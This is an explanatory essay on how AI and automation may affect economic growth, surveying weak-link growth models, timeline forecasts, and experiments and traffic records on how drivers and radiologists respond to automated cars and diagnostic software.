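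Retraining that only half works still raises output a lot here. With an elasticity of 0.5, output is 25.6 if the newcomers are half as productive as the incumbents. A rule that closes one task reduces output more. Suppose the last task needs a licence that only its present holder has, so the other 19 workers share the two open tasks. Output then falls from 44.4 to 16.5. If workers are paid what they add to output, the licence holder earns 13.6 and the others about 0.15 each, whereas everyone would earn 2.2 if the task were open. The holder therefore has a strong incentive to defend the licence, and a firm that could build a machine for the task has an equally strong incentive to do so.

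Real entry barriers are rarely this absolute, and many protect the public from incompetent work. Automation can also lower them. Gans notes that if technology removes the most demanding part of an occupation, more people can do what is left, and employment may rise while wages fall.

The same question applies to the paper's estimate for office work. Jones and Tonetti suppose that AI does all cognitive labour, which accounts for a third of GDP, with infinite productivity. With an elasticity of 0.3, GDP rises by only 18%. But this calculation doesn't count the work that displaced workers could do elsewhere in the economy. If they made up half the workforce and could do the other half's jobs equally well, the formula would give a gain of about 48%. Software accounts for 2% of GDP, and an unlimited supply of it would add less than 1%.

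Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports a similar estimate, from Jones's journal article on AI and growth, of a 19% gain from replacing all cognitive labour, now taken as half of all inputs. The formula gives 19% at an elasticity of 0.2 and 35% at 0.3, and nobody can measure the elasticity precisely enough to tell those two values apart.

### Two simulated futures

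These are one-time gains. Growth can keep accelerating only if automation also speeds up the discovery of new ideas, so the last part of the paper adds research. In this version of the model, the economy spends a fixed share of output on research, and new ideas make machines much better and people slightly better. Better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks. This raises output, and with it research spending, in a loop that Jones and Tonetti call a flywheel.

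In the first simulation, machines keep the 3.6-point advantage they have had across private business. Growth rises from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be at constant growth. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, which gives them a 9.5-point advantage. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In Jones's updated slides from May 2026, growth in the second simulation reaches 13% by 2040, while the first changes little.

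The equations produce infinite income when nothing else runs out, but this result is not a forecast. The fast case also begins with growth of 4.2% in 2020, about twice the actual American rate. It shows how long weak links would delay a growth explosion even if every machine had been improving as fast as computers.

Each simulation has three versions. In the first, about 3% of tasks always need a person. In the second, machines eventually do every task. In the third, the share of tasks that need a person keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. If past patterns continue, growth is almost identical in all three for 75 years. After that, it explodes if machines do everything, but drops to 0.5% a year if some tasks stay human. That is the rate at which people are assumed to get better at their tasks. We therefore could not tell from growth figures over the next few decades which version describes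 our economy.

Whether growth explodes in the third version depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ. When total output rises by 1%, research spending rises too, and the resulting ideas eventually raise income per person by Φ%. If Φ is above 1, each increase in output leads to a larger one and growth explodes. If it is below 1, growth settles at Φn/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth. In the slow simulation Φ is 0.95, so with 1% population growth, growth would very slowly approach 19% a year. With a Φ of 0.9, it would approach 9%. In the fast simulation Φ is 2.06.

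Because Φ is so close to 1, the distant future of the slow case is very uncertain. In the January slides, with an elasticity of 0.5, Φ was 1.40 and growth exploded, although that took more than a century. The March draft's printed parameters don't quite reproduce its own Φ of 0.95. Under the paper's formula, they imply a long-run capital share of 0.41 rather than the 0.36 given in the text, which would put Φ at about 1.1. The prediction of a slow start is much less sensitive to these changes than any prediction about long-run growth.

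### What the critics would change

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, accepts the paper as a measurement of the past. His complaint is that nothing in it is specific to AI, so it is unlikely to move anybody who thinks AI differs from earlier machines. He proposes five changes:

- Researchers could aim their work at the bottleneck tasks, whereas in the model new ideas help all machine-run tasks alike.
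- AI research could improve AI itself, separately from general progress.
- AI could change the process of discovery, for example by helping scientists combine earlier work, so parameters from past decades may not hold.
- Digital workers could form a third input, which firms accumulate through their own investment.
- Better machines could help people within a bottleneck task instead of only replacing them.

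Research aimed at bottlenecks seems to me the most important of these omissions because, as in the licence example, the task that holds everything up is also the one where a machine would earn the most. Past inventors had the same incentive, though, and the historical automation rate already includes their efforts. To raise that rate, AI would have to make bottleneck tasks easier to automate than they used to be, not just more rewarding.

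Digital workers change less than they appear to. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a new way of doing a task has the same effect as a more productive machine, so an AI agent that can do any office job would enter as a large jump in machine productivity across many tasks. It would add speed, because firms can copy software much faster than they can build factories. Coey concedes that proposing extensions is far easier than building them.

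Peter McCluskey accepts the model but disputes its timing. In Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), he expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fast simulation. Jones and Tonetti list some tasks that people seem likely to keep doing for decades, such as helping a confused dementia patient through the night or running a kindergarten class. McCluskey thinks that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at any of these tasks that growth requires. He expects robots capable of general labour around the end of this decade, and argues that the model's data, which end between 2017 and 2023, are too early to show AI's effect.

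His evidence is strongest for cognitive work, where the length of tasks that AI can complete has grown very quickly. He extends the trend to physical work because he thinks robot software now learns in a general way and mostly needs more data and computing, which leaves ordinary hardware engineering as the main constraint. If he is wrong about robots, his forecast loses most of its support, because jobs such as electrician and kindergarten teacher would still need people.

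McCluskey also says that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human. It would no longer be a reason to expect people to hold growth back, but scarce energy or land, which he accepts will remain limits, would restrict output through the same formula. Erdil and Besiroglu, in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), object that people who cite physical limits seldom calculate how much growth those limits would allow. An energy shortage that capped growth at 40% a year would not support a prediction of 3%.

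Research is the most likely place for a faster feedback loop. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2025) models research on software, on hardware and in the rest of the economy, with progress in each field helping the others. Growth can explode if these effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. A laboratory that automates its own software research also needs fewer outside partners than a trucking firm or a hospital. Benjamin Jones (2025) in effect replies that research has weak links too. If AI removes all limits on 17 of 20 research tasks and the other three are slow experiments, research speeds up by a fixed multiple and then stops accelerating. Moving people into those three tasks wouldn't help much if the delay comes from building a chip factory or running a clinical trial.

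### Slow diffusion

In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms adopt a machine as soon as it becomes cheaper. Real firms have usually taken much longer. In testimony to the US Senate Banking Committee, Rinehart (2026) cited farm tractors and the electrification of factories as precedents. Factory electrification was not complete until the 1940s. Rinehart drew on the economic historian Paul David, who called it "a long-delayed and far from automatic business". According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*, earlier technologies took years or decades to appear in economic data.

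Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave the best-known version of this argument for AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption. Methods can improve within months, while organisations take years to change their procedures, retrain staff and settle who is responsible for errors. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the economic effects to take decades, and they expect a growing share of human work to consist of supervising AI.

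The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very rapid progress, replied with *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), which argued that chatbots had already spread unusually fast because individual workers started using them without waiting for their institutions. This argument is convincing for tasks like drafting a letter, but less so for work like hauling freight, where Kodiak's trucks need a certified inspection regardless of customer demand.

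Members of both camps later co-wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until it became generally capable in a strong sense, and that such an AI, if deployed in the near future, would not. They still disagree mainly about when such a system will exist and how much of the world's work it could do without help.

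### What the forecasts assume about people

In its November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. It gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

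*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) gives much later dates. Its panel, polled in April and May, estimated when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens this century. The median estimate was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with strong records of accurate predictions.

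Part of the gap arises because the questions differ. AI research is one field, and a laboratory can reorganise it without anyone's permission. A milestone that covers every office occupation is a weak-link measure, because the date depends on the hardest occupation to automate. Neither milestone requires any hospital or bank to have adopted the system, and the institute's excludes mainly physical work. A forecast of 2027 for automated researchers is therefore compatible with Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation if the other tasks stay unautomated for long enough, and with growth far above their fast simulation if they don't.

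Forecasts of growth itself vary at least as widely. Jones and Tonetti cite Acemoglu (2024), who expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, and Aghion and Bunel (2024), who recalculated the figure as 0.7. McCluskey's forecast is at the high end, at 30%.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they differ on what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less because they differ on how soon it will arrive. The experts also strongly favoured targeted help such as retraining. In the 20-task economy, that kind of policy helps raise output from 6.7 towards 44.

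## Controlled experiments with drivers and clinicians

In the economic models, people can respond to a machine by moving their time to other tasks or changing jobs. In practice, people also change how they do work that involves the machine. A driver may push in front of a cautious robotaxi, and a doctor may trust a program too much or too little. Researchers can observe these responses by varying the machine and keeping everything else the same.

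### Who goes first at a junction

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Game-theoretic Strategies in Mixed Traffic*, tested drivers in a simulator using situations from game theory, in which one driver's best choice depends on what the other does. Drivers were more likely to exploit automated cars that drove conservatively. Drivers travelling parallel to an aggressive automated car became more passive, but their manoeuvres were riskier and left less time to avoid a collision.

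A similar experiment shows how large the effect can be. Yang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles*, tested 50 New York drivers in virtual reality with a steering wheel and pedals. Each driver repeatedly reached a junction at about the same moment as an automated car, with yield signs on both roads. The automated car always gave way, never gave way, or followed a neural network trained on how pairs of human drivers had decided who went first. Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, later published counts of who crossed first. The totals below cover the three junction layouts in which one vehicle clearly had priority.

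| Automated car | Human went first when the car had priority | Human went first when the human had priority |
|---|---|---|
| Always yields | 54 of 75 | 61 of 75 |
| Imitates human drivers | 34 of 75 | 52 of 75 |
| Never yields | 3 of 71 | 4 of 74 |

When the car had priority, drivers went first in 72% of meetings with the always-yielding car, compared with 45% for the car that imitated people. When the drivers had priority, they went first 81% of the time with the always-yielding car and 69% with the imitating car. Priority therefore changed the outcome much less with the always-yielding car.

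Not all of this is exploitation, because the always-yielding car slowed down whatever the human did, and many drivers were just going ahead after it yielded. Each driver also met each type of car only four times, which left little chance to learn how it behaved and plan around it.

Drivers reported less stress and hesitated less with the car that imitated people. Broaddus and colleagues then fitted a formula that predicts a driver's acceleration from the recent movements of both vehicles. In one layout, drivers who let the automated car go first braked when the yielding or imitating car came close. They accelerated behind the car that never yielded, apparently because they expected it to be out of the way in time. So a car that never yields can be easy to coordinate with if it is predictable, although a fleet of them would be undesirable at junctions where people have priority.

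A company that runs cautious cars therefore loses time. It can recover some of that time by making the cars more assertive or more like human drivers, but they still depend on the other driver.

### Which drivers become bolder

A bold minority of drivers may matter more here than the average driver. *Behavioral adaptation in mixed traffic* (2026) describes a simulator experiment in which 36 drivers turned left and changed lanes among defensive automated cars. The share of vehicles that were automated ranged from 0% to 75%. As that share rose, aggressive and moderate drivers made bolder lane changes, but only aggressive drivers made bolder left turns. Defensive drivers' behavior did not change significantly in either task.

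*Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic* (Ma and Zhang, 2022) reports a web-based experiment in which aggressive and moderate drivers felt more anxious and less comfortable with automated cars than with human-driven ones, and were also more likely to behave aggressively towards them. If discomfort causes some of this aggression, making automated cars more predictable might reduce it without making them more forceful.

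Drivers may also respond to what they believe about automated cars. In TRL's *Driver responses to encountering automated vehicles in an urban environment* (2017), 60 drivers crossed a stream of traffic in a simulator after reading a description of how self-driving cars behave. Every vehicle in the stream drove identically, and only a sensor on the roof marked some as automated. Drivers pulled into smaller gaps when 80% of the vehicles carried sensors than when 20% did. But they did not accept smaller gaps in front of an automated car than in front of a human-driven one, so they seem to have judged the traffic as a whole. TRL called its conclusions tentative because the study was an exploratory pilot. It also suggested that drivers at the time knew too little about automated cars to treat them differently from other vehicles.

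### Following an automated truck

The evidence on following distance looks more reassuring. In *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), 63 drivers drove a simulated motorway up to four times, with automated trucks making up 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the vehicles generated around them. As automated trucks became more common, the share of following time that drivers spent less than 1.5 seconds behind the vehicle ahead fell from 28.5% to 18.1%.

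Chen and colleagues attribute this to a change in which vehicles drivers followed. Drivers spent 8% of their following time behind a truck at the lowest penetration rate and 48% at the highest, and they kept longer gaps behind trucks than behind cars. Neither the gaps behind cars nor those behind trucks changed significantly as trucks became more common.

The published averages allow a rough check of this explanation:

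| Trucks' share of generated traffic | Following time behind a truck | Short gaps behind cars | Short gaps behind trucks | Short gaps overall (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.8% | 29.4% | 16.0% | 28.4% |
| 80%, with gaps as at 20% | 47.6% | 29.4% | 16.0% | 23.0% |
| 80%, as observed | 47.6% | 24.6% | 11.7% | 18.5% |

The middle row is a hypothetical case that changes the mix of vehicles but not drivers' behaviour, and it produces a little over half of the fall. The rest comes from somewhat longer gaps behind both cars and trucks. The researchers report no change because those differences could be due to chance, but the data do not rule out a modest adaptation.

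A longer gap also did not reduce every risk for these drivers. Near-collisions with the vehicle ahead were about as frequent at every penetration rate, because most happened when a driver closed quickly on a slower vehicle near a ramp.

### Why the driving results can both hold

Drivers in Zhang's and Chen's experiments faced different incentives. When two vehicles need the same piece of road, only one can go first, so a driver who expects the machine to give way can save several seconds by going. A driver behind an automated truck gains little by closing the gap, and can overtake if the truck is slow. The same person could therefore cut in front of a cautious robotaxi but hang back from an automated truck. The two experiments also measure different things, since the average gap on a motorway can lengthen without any driver changing how they treat a particular vehicle.

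Chen's result is harder to reconcile with other experiments on following. Saljoqi, Orsini and Rossi (2026) had 160 people drive on a simulated highway where between 0% and 75% of the cars were automated. Average time headway, a measure close to the time gap, shortened by 9.9% to 17.3% when the automated cars were cautious and by 8.6% to 13.2% when they were aggressive. Saljoqi, Ceccato and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Behavioral Adaptation of Human-Driven Vehicles in Interactions with Automated Vehicles*, had predicted a larger effect for cautious cars, reasoning that a driver can safely follow a predictable vehicle more closely. Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles*, also found that simulator drivers kept shorter headways behind automated cars.

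The trucks' size is the most obvious explanation for the difference. Chen's trucks were 15 metres long and filled much of the view in a headset, and people tend to underestimate distances in virtual reality. Every truck in the experiment was automated, so the experiment could not separate drivers' reactions to a truck's length from their reactions to its software. An experiment with human-driven and automated versions of both cars and trucks would separate them. Earlier studies on real roads found that people followed light trucks and vans more closely than cars, so the truck effect may even reverse outside a simulator.

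In Chen's data, stable differences between drivers accounted for 52% to 61% of the variation in the main driving measures, while road layout, the share of trucks and the order of the drives together accounted for at most 10%. Traffic models that use one typical driver would therefore miss the minority of bold drivers that a cautious robotaxi has to deal with.

### Radiologists who get a second opinion from software

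Driving experiments measure how people act towards a machine, while medical experiments more often test whether a machine's advice improves a person's decisions. In the best-known medical experiment, reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, 2023), professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays from past patients and estimated the probability of various conditions. They saw either the image alone or the image with the software's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both.

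The software alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists. Its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, but the clinical history did. Confident predictions helped the radiologists, while uncertain ones tended to make them less accurate.

Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' answers with those of an ideal reasoner given the same information, and identified two mistakes. Radiologists gave the software too little weight compared with their own judgement. They also treated its prediction as independent evidence, although both opinions came from the same image. Economists call this second mistake correlation neglect. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless radiologists could be taught to avoid these mistakes, a hospital should usually give a case to either a radiologist or the software, rather than to a radiologist assisted by the software.

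Later work suggested that it would be hard to fix the problem by choosing which doctors use AI. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) studied 140 radiologists across 15 diagnostic tasks. Neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicted who would benefit. The software's errors mattered much more, because wrong predictions made radiologists' diagnoses less accurate.

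In a fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found that people also put in less effort when the AI seemed confident. The best policy they found automated the cases where the AI was confident and gave people the uncertain ones along with the AI's prediction, though showing the prediction added almost nothing.

### When a helper makes the decision worse

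*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) explains when correlation neglect matters. In its model, a person and an AI each draw on part of a common pool of evidence, and the overlap is the fraction of the AI's information that the person already has. An ideal reasoner never does worse with more information, since they could ignore it, but a person who counts shared evidence twice does worse whenever the distortion outweighs what the AI adds.

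A simplified numerical example, not taken from the paper, illustrates the effect. Suppose a doctor has ten equally informative, independent pieces of evidence about a tumour's size. Software has some number of pieces, including some the doctor already has. The doctor averages the two estimates, weighting each by the amount of evidence behind it. Error is the expected squared error, scaled so that one piece of evidence gives an error of 1.

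| Software's evidence | Doctor alone | Software alone | Both, shared evidence counted twice | Both, shared evidence counted once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 pieces, all shared | 0.100 | 0.250 | 0.112 | 0.100 |
| 10 pieces, 5 shared | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.075 | 0.067 |
| 18 pieces, 9 shared | 0.100 | 0.056 | 0.059 | 0.053 |

With weak software that adds no new information, the doctor would do better not to look at its output. With software about as good as the doctor, the two together do better than either alone, even though the doctor makes the mistake. With strong software, the hospital gets the best available result by leaving the doctor out. The doctor in the last row still has evidence that the software lacks, and would improve the decision by using it properly.

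The full model produces three patterns, depending on overlap. When overlap is low, assistance helps from the start, and full automation overtakes it once the AI is good enough. When overlap is intermediate, weak AI makes decisions worse, somewhat better AI makes the pair the best choice, and strong AI does best alone. When overlap is high, assistance is never the best choice, so as the AI improves, the best choice switches directly from the person alone to the AI alone.

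Amin and colleagues argue that the overlap depends mainly on the field of work and stays about the same as AI improves. If so, better software does not cure correlation neglect, and removing the person eventually becomes the better choice unless people learn to use the advice better. Hospitals therefore have a reason to train radiologists in combining evidence, and to remove them if the training fails.

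The model leaves out the radiologists' other mistake, which was to give the software too little weight. In the example, suppose the doctor gives the software's evidence half the weight it should have. The error in the first row falls from 0.112 to 0.104, because the software there is useless and is better ignored. In the last row, the error rises from 0.059 to 0.065. Underweighting therefore does the least harm with the weak software of the past and more with strong software, where it adds to the case for automation.

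### Redesigning the work around the software

Experiments with past X-rays measure what doctors decide. Randomised trials in working clinics can also measure how much staff time the software saves and what happens to patients, and the results on these measures often differ.

The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard mammography screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening supported by AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the mammograms with the highest scores, and one radiologist read the rest. The final results appeared in *The Lancet* in 2026, following earlier reports on detection and workload.

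| | Measure | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Accuracy | Share of cancers caught at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Accuracy | False alarms | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Workload | Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Patient outcome | Cancers appearing between screenings, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Accuracy rose and radiologists did 44% fewer readings, but the effect on patients is less clear. Cancers that appear between screenings tend to be dangerous, so fewer would be better, but the true effect on their number could be anywhere from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial was designed to show only that the AI-supported method was not much worse on this measure, and it succeeded. Nobody yet knows whether fewer women will die. Some of the extra cancers found at screening might never have caused harm.

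LungIMPACT was a British trial of software that moves suspicious chest X-rays up the queue. According to UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led it, the trial tested only prioritisation and did not change the usual care pathway. The software was available in both groups, so the trial does not measure whether AI makes X-ray readings more accurate. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with prioritisation and 46 days without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

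The 53-day median wait for a CT scan includes many scans that nobody considered urgent. Of the 13,347 scans in the data, 2,766 took place within 14 days of the X-ray, and these probably include most of the urgent ones. The median wait for these 2,766 scans was eight days in both groups. The health service's standard for a suspicious X-ray is 72 hours, and AuntMinnie's *Study finds that AI fails to speed lung cancer diagnosis* reports that hospitals struggle to meet it largely because they have too few radiologists. The 13 hours the software saved are about 7% of an eight-day wait. Woznitza and colleagues recommend that hospitals leave this kind of prioritisation out of their AI systems in this setting.

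The earlier trial that halved the time to diagnosis by having radiographers read X-rays immediately used no AI. *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest* (Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues, 2022) tested the change in one London hospital and included only 49 people with lung cancer, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Still, redesigning the workflow did better than adding AI to an unchanged one. Part of what a hospital gains from buying software may come from the reorganisation that the purchase prompts.

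### What happens after the experiment ends

Most of these experiments end before people have adapted. Chen's drivers got used to the simulator within an hour, and their average gap shortened by 0.13 seconds with each successive drive. Over four drives, the gap shortened by about 0.4 seconds, as much as it differed between the lowest and highest shares of trucks. Chen and colleagues corrected for this by varying the order of the drives, but they could not measure how the same people would drive after three years among real automated trucks. Each person in a simulator also drives alone among programmed vehicles, so they never see another driver cut in front of a robotaxi without consequence and decide to try it.

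Skill changes even more slowly. The radiologists who read mammograms alone in MASAI had trained in a system where a colleague also read most images. Later radiologists may learn mostly by reading alone, with the software's marks already on the screen. If they are worse at spotting cancers the software misses, the trial's accuracy figures will not apply to them.

Hospitals also decide how to use the time saved, and trials do not test that decision. A screening service with 44% fewer readings could employ fewer radiologists, screen more women, or move staff to the clinics that examine women with suspicious images. There is some reason to move staff, because 1,110 women in MASAI's AI group were sent to those clinics, compared with 1,027 in the comparison group. A service that cut posts based only on the drop in readings could create a new queue at the clinics.

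An intervention can also help or harm patients outside the treated group. LungIMPACT assigned prioritisation by day, and all patients at a hospital shared the same scanners. If the software had got some patients scanned sooner, it might have delayed scans for those X-rayed on other days. The trial would then have counted that delay as part of the software's benefit and overstated what a hospital would gain by using it every day.

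## Traffic records and incidents from driverless cars

Unlike simulator studies, records from public roads show how people behave around driverless cars when a mistake can injure somebody. But researchers don't control who meets which car, so other explanations are harder to rule out than in an experiment. Much of the work on these records concerns an old prediction that people will take advantage of a car that always gives way.

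### The game of chicken at a crosswalk

*Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) compares crossing a street to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Pedestrians usually let cars go first, even where the law gives pedestrians priority, because they have far more to lose in a collision and can't be sure the driver is sober and paying attention. An automated car obeys the law and doesn't get drunk, so if it has room to brake, a pedestrian can step out and expect it to stop, and a cyclist can ride in the middle of the lane in front of it.

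The argument depends on people recognising automated cars. Suppose a pedestrian will step out if the chance of the car failing to stop is below 1 in 100,000. If human drivers fail once in 1,000 times and automated cars once in a million, the pedestrian waits for human drivers and steps out in front of automated cars. A pedestrian who can't tell them apart must go by the average risk, which drops below 1 in 100,000 only when more than 99% of cars are automated. According to The Drive's *pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell*, Millard-Ball's paper includes the same caveat, that uncertainty may keep people waiting at the kerb. This uncertainty does little to protect Waymo's robotaxis, because their sensors make them easy to spot.

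According to UC Santa Cruz, his university at the time, Millard-Ball concluded that always giving way would slow automated cars in cities and might hamper their adoption. Other road users would then be a complementary bottleneck, since better driving software would not shorten a trip that pedestrians keep interrupting. Taking human drivers off the road would not necessarily solve this, because Millard-Ball pointed out that automated cars could also cut in on one another, each relying on the other to brake.

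### Cut-ins in front of Waymo's cars

Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, looked for this behaviour in lane changes. They used the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of nine-second recordings from sensors on Waymo's cars. The sensors also track surrounding traffic, so the recordings show drivers cutting in front of other human drivers as well as in front of the Waymo. A program searched 25,906 recordings for these cut-ins and measured the gap between the back of the car moving in and the front of the car behind it at the moment the first car entered the lane.

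| | In front of the Waymo | In front of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-ins | 706 | 3,172 |
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gap under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Gap of 5 to 10 m | 58.9% | 37.4% |
| Gap of 10 m or more | 32.0% | 48.2% |
| Median speed of the car moving in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |
| Median speed advantage over the car behind | 6.9 km/h | 3.8 km/h |

Gaps under 10 m made up 68.0% of cut-ins in front of the Waymo and 51.8% of other cut-ins, which fits Millard-Ball's prediction. But gaps under 5 m were rarer in front of the Waymo, and they should have been more common if drivers were simply bolder around Waymos. The gaps in front of Waymos also varied less, perhaps because every Waymo runs similar software and keeps similar distances, while some human drivers tailgate and others leave a lot of room.

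Several other things could explain the two-metre difference. Cut-ins on the Waymo happened at higher speeds, but when Alhuraish and colleagues compared only cases where the car behind was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h, the medians were still 7.51 m and 9.25 m. They could not remove the effect of Waymo's own driving. A Waymo tends to leave more space ahead of it, which may let in drivers who would not have found room elsewhere. The comparison cars were also up to 75 m from the Waymo, possibly in denser traffic.

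There are also reasons to doubt the measurements. Half of the lane changes lasted between 0.5 and 0.6 seconds, barely longer than the minimum the program accepted, so some may not be complete lane changes. The paper also gives the smallest distance during each manoeuvre, with medians of 12.1 m for the Waymo and 13.2 m for human drivers, a difference of only 1.1 m. By the paper's definitions, that distance cannot exceed the gap at entry, so the two measures presumably use different points on the vehicles. The dataset also dates from 2021, when few drivers had much practice with robotaxis.

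Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations. Drivers may exploit the Waymo, knowing that it won't speed up to block them, or they may have judged, correctly, that it is safe to move in front of a car that brakes smoothly and reliably. The researchers see support for the first explanation in the drivers' larger speed advantage over the Waymo, which they describe as closing in on it. But in 91% of these cut-ins the driver was going at least as fast as the Waymo, so the gap was steady or growing. At the median speeds, the smaller gap in front of the Waymo would grow to match the gap in front of human drivers in a little over two seconds. The Waymo typically braked very gently, slowing by 2.4 km/h in the two seconds after a cut-in, compared with 1.4 km/h for human drivers. The cut-ins had little effect on the Waymo, so the second explanation fits at least as well as the first.

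The cause matters less to engineers, because the car has to handle short gaps either way. Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that automated cars keep at least two metres of extra distance on highways, though the larger gap might also lead more drivers to cut in.

### A model of what cut-ins do to traffic

Two metres hardly matter to one car, but many cut-ins could slow a whole road. *The Impact of Cut-ins on Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Flow* (Song, 2026) models this in two steps. The first is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first, knowing how a follower will respond. The leader is a human driver who wants to change lanes, and the follower is the car behind the gap. The driver's payoff rises with the speed and space gained in the new lane, and falls with the effort of the manoeuvre and any conflict. The driver expects an automated follower to brake, so a tight cut-in carries almost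 no penalty, but expects a human follower to hold its speed, which makes the penalty for the same cut-in very large.

In Song's numerical solution of the game, drivers moved in front of an automated car when the gap was at least 12 m, but wanted about 23 m to move in front of a human driver. Song calls the range between these two distances the exploitation window.

The second step converts cut-ins into lost capacity. Each lane change makes traffic flow as if the road held more cars than it does. If the apparent increase is ε, the most traffic the road can carry falls in proportion to 1/(1 + ε). Ordinary lane changes contribute part of ε, and cut-ins on automated cars contribute

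α × P × m × (1 − m)

Here m is the penetration rate (the share of cars that are automated), P is the chance that a gap falls in the range drivers exploit, and α is a scaling factor. The product m(1 − m) appears because each of these cut-ins involves one human driver and one automated car. It is about 0.01 when 1% of cars are automated and 0.09 at 10%, and it peaks at 0.25 when half the cars are automated.

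On a simulated road, capacity fell from about 1,400 vehicles an hour with no automated cars to about 1,300 when half were automated. It was lowest when about 45% of cars were automated, and exceeded the all-human level only above 85%. The low point comes before 50% because Song's automated cars wait for larger gaps before changing lanes, so ordinary lane changes become rarer as the automated share grows. If lane changes decline in proportion to that share, capacity is always lowest at half the share where it returns to the all-human level. The 45% and 85% figures are therefore nearly a single result, and both depend on how large a gap the automated cars require.

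The main assumptions are these:

- All human drivers are equally calculating, can tell which cars are automated, and know that those cars will brake.
- An automated car always yields to a cut-in, and drivers expect that a human never will.
- Gaps in front of automated cars vary in the same way as gaps in front of human drivers.
- An aggressive cut-in disturbs the traffic behind it for 20 seconds, and an ordinary lane change for 2.
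- Automated cars bring no benefit of their own, such as following more closely.

Song chose the parameters rather than fitting them to recorded traffic. The 20-second duration matters a great deal, since capacity falls by about 1% if the disturbance lasts 5 seconds and 9% if it lasts 25.

The Waymo recordings also cast doubt on the gap sizes assumed in the model. More than half of the cut-ins on human drivers were into gaps under 10 m, whereas the model's driver would have required 23 m. The traffic simulation uses an even wider window, from 10 to 30 m. With 30 vehicles per kilometre, its formula gives a 36% chance that a gap falls in that window. If the window instead ran between the two medians in the Waymo data, 7.6 and 9.6 m, the chance would be 5%, and the 7% loss of capacity would fall to about 1%. This is only a rough check, because medians are not the smallest gaps that drivers accept,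 but it suggests that the direction of Song's result is more reliable than its size. At a penetration rate of 1%, the loss in the model is well under half a percent.

Song proposes that automated cars follow more closely where many people change lanes, instead of leaving an extra buffer. They would also sometimes refuse to let a driver in.

### Simulations that find gains

Other simulations find that automated cars raise capacity. In Kumar, Chakraborty and Peruru (2026), *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow*, the cars learned to drive by trial and error, with rewards for safety, comfort, fuel economy and an efficient distance from the car ahead. A road with only these cars carried about 7.5% more traffic than a road with only human drivers. The cars could change speed but not lanes, so nobody could cut in front of them.

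Lyu, Guo and Roncoli (2026), in *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic*, also left out lane changes, but based their cars' behaviour on recordings of real human and automated driving. Compared with human drivers, automated cars kept longer time gaps at 36 km/h and shorter ones at 72 and 108 km/h. Adding them therefore reduced the flow of slow traffic and increased the flow of fast traffic. In congestion, a road with only automated cars carried the least traffic. Slowdowns also tended to grow as they passed along a line of automated cars. In the worst conditions at 36 km/h, a slowdown could be about 3.5 times as large at the end of a line of 100 vehicles as at the front.

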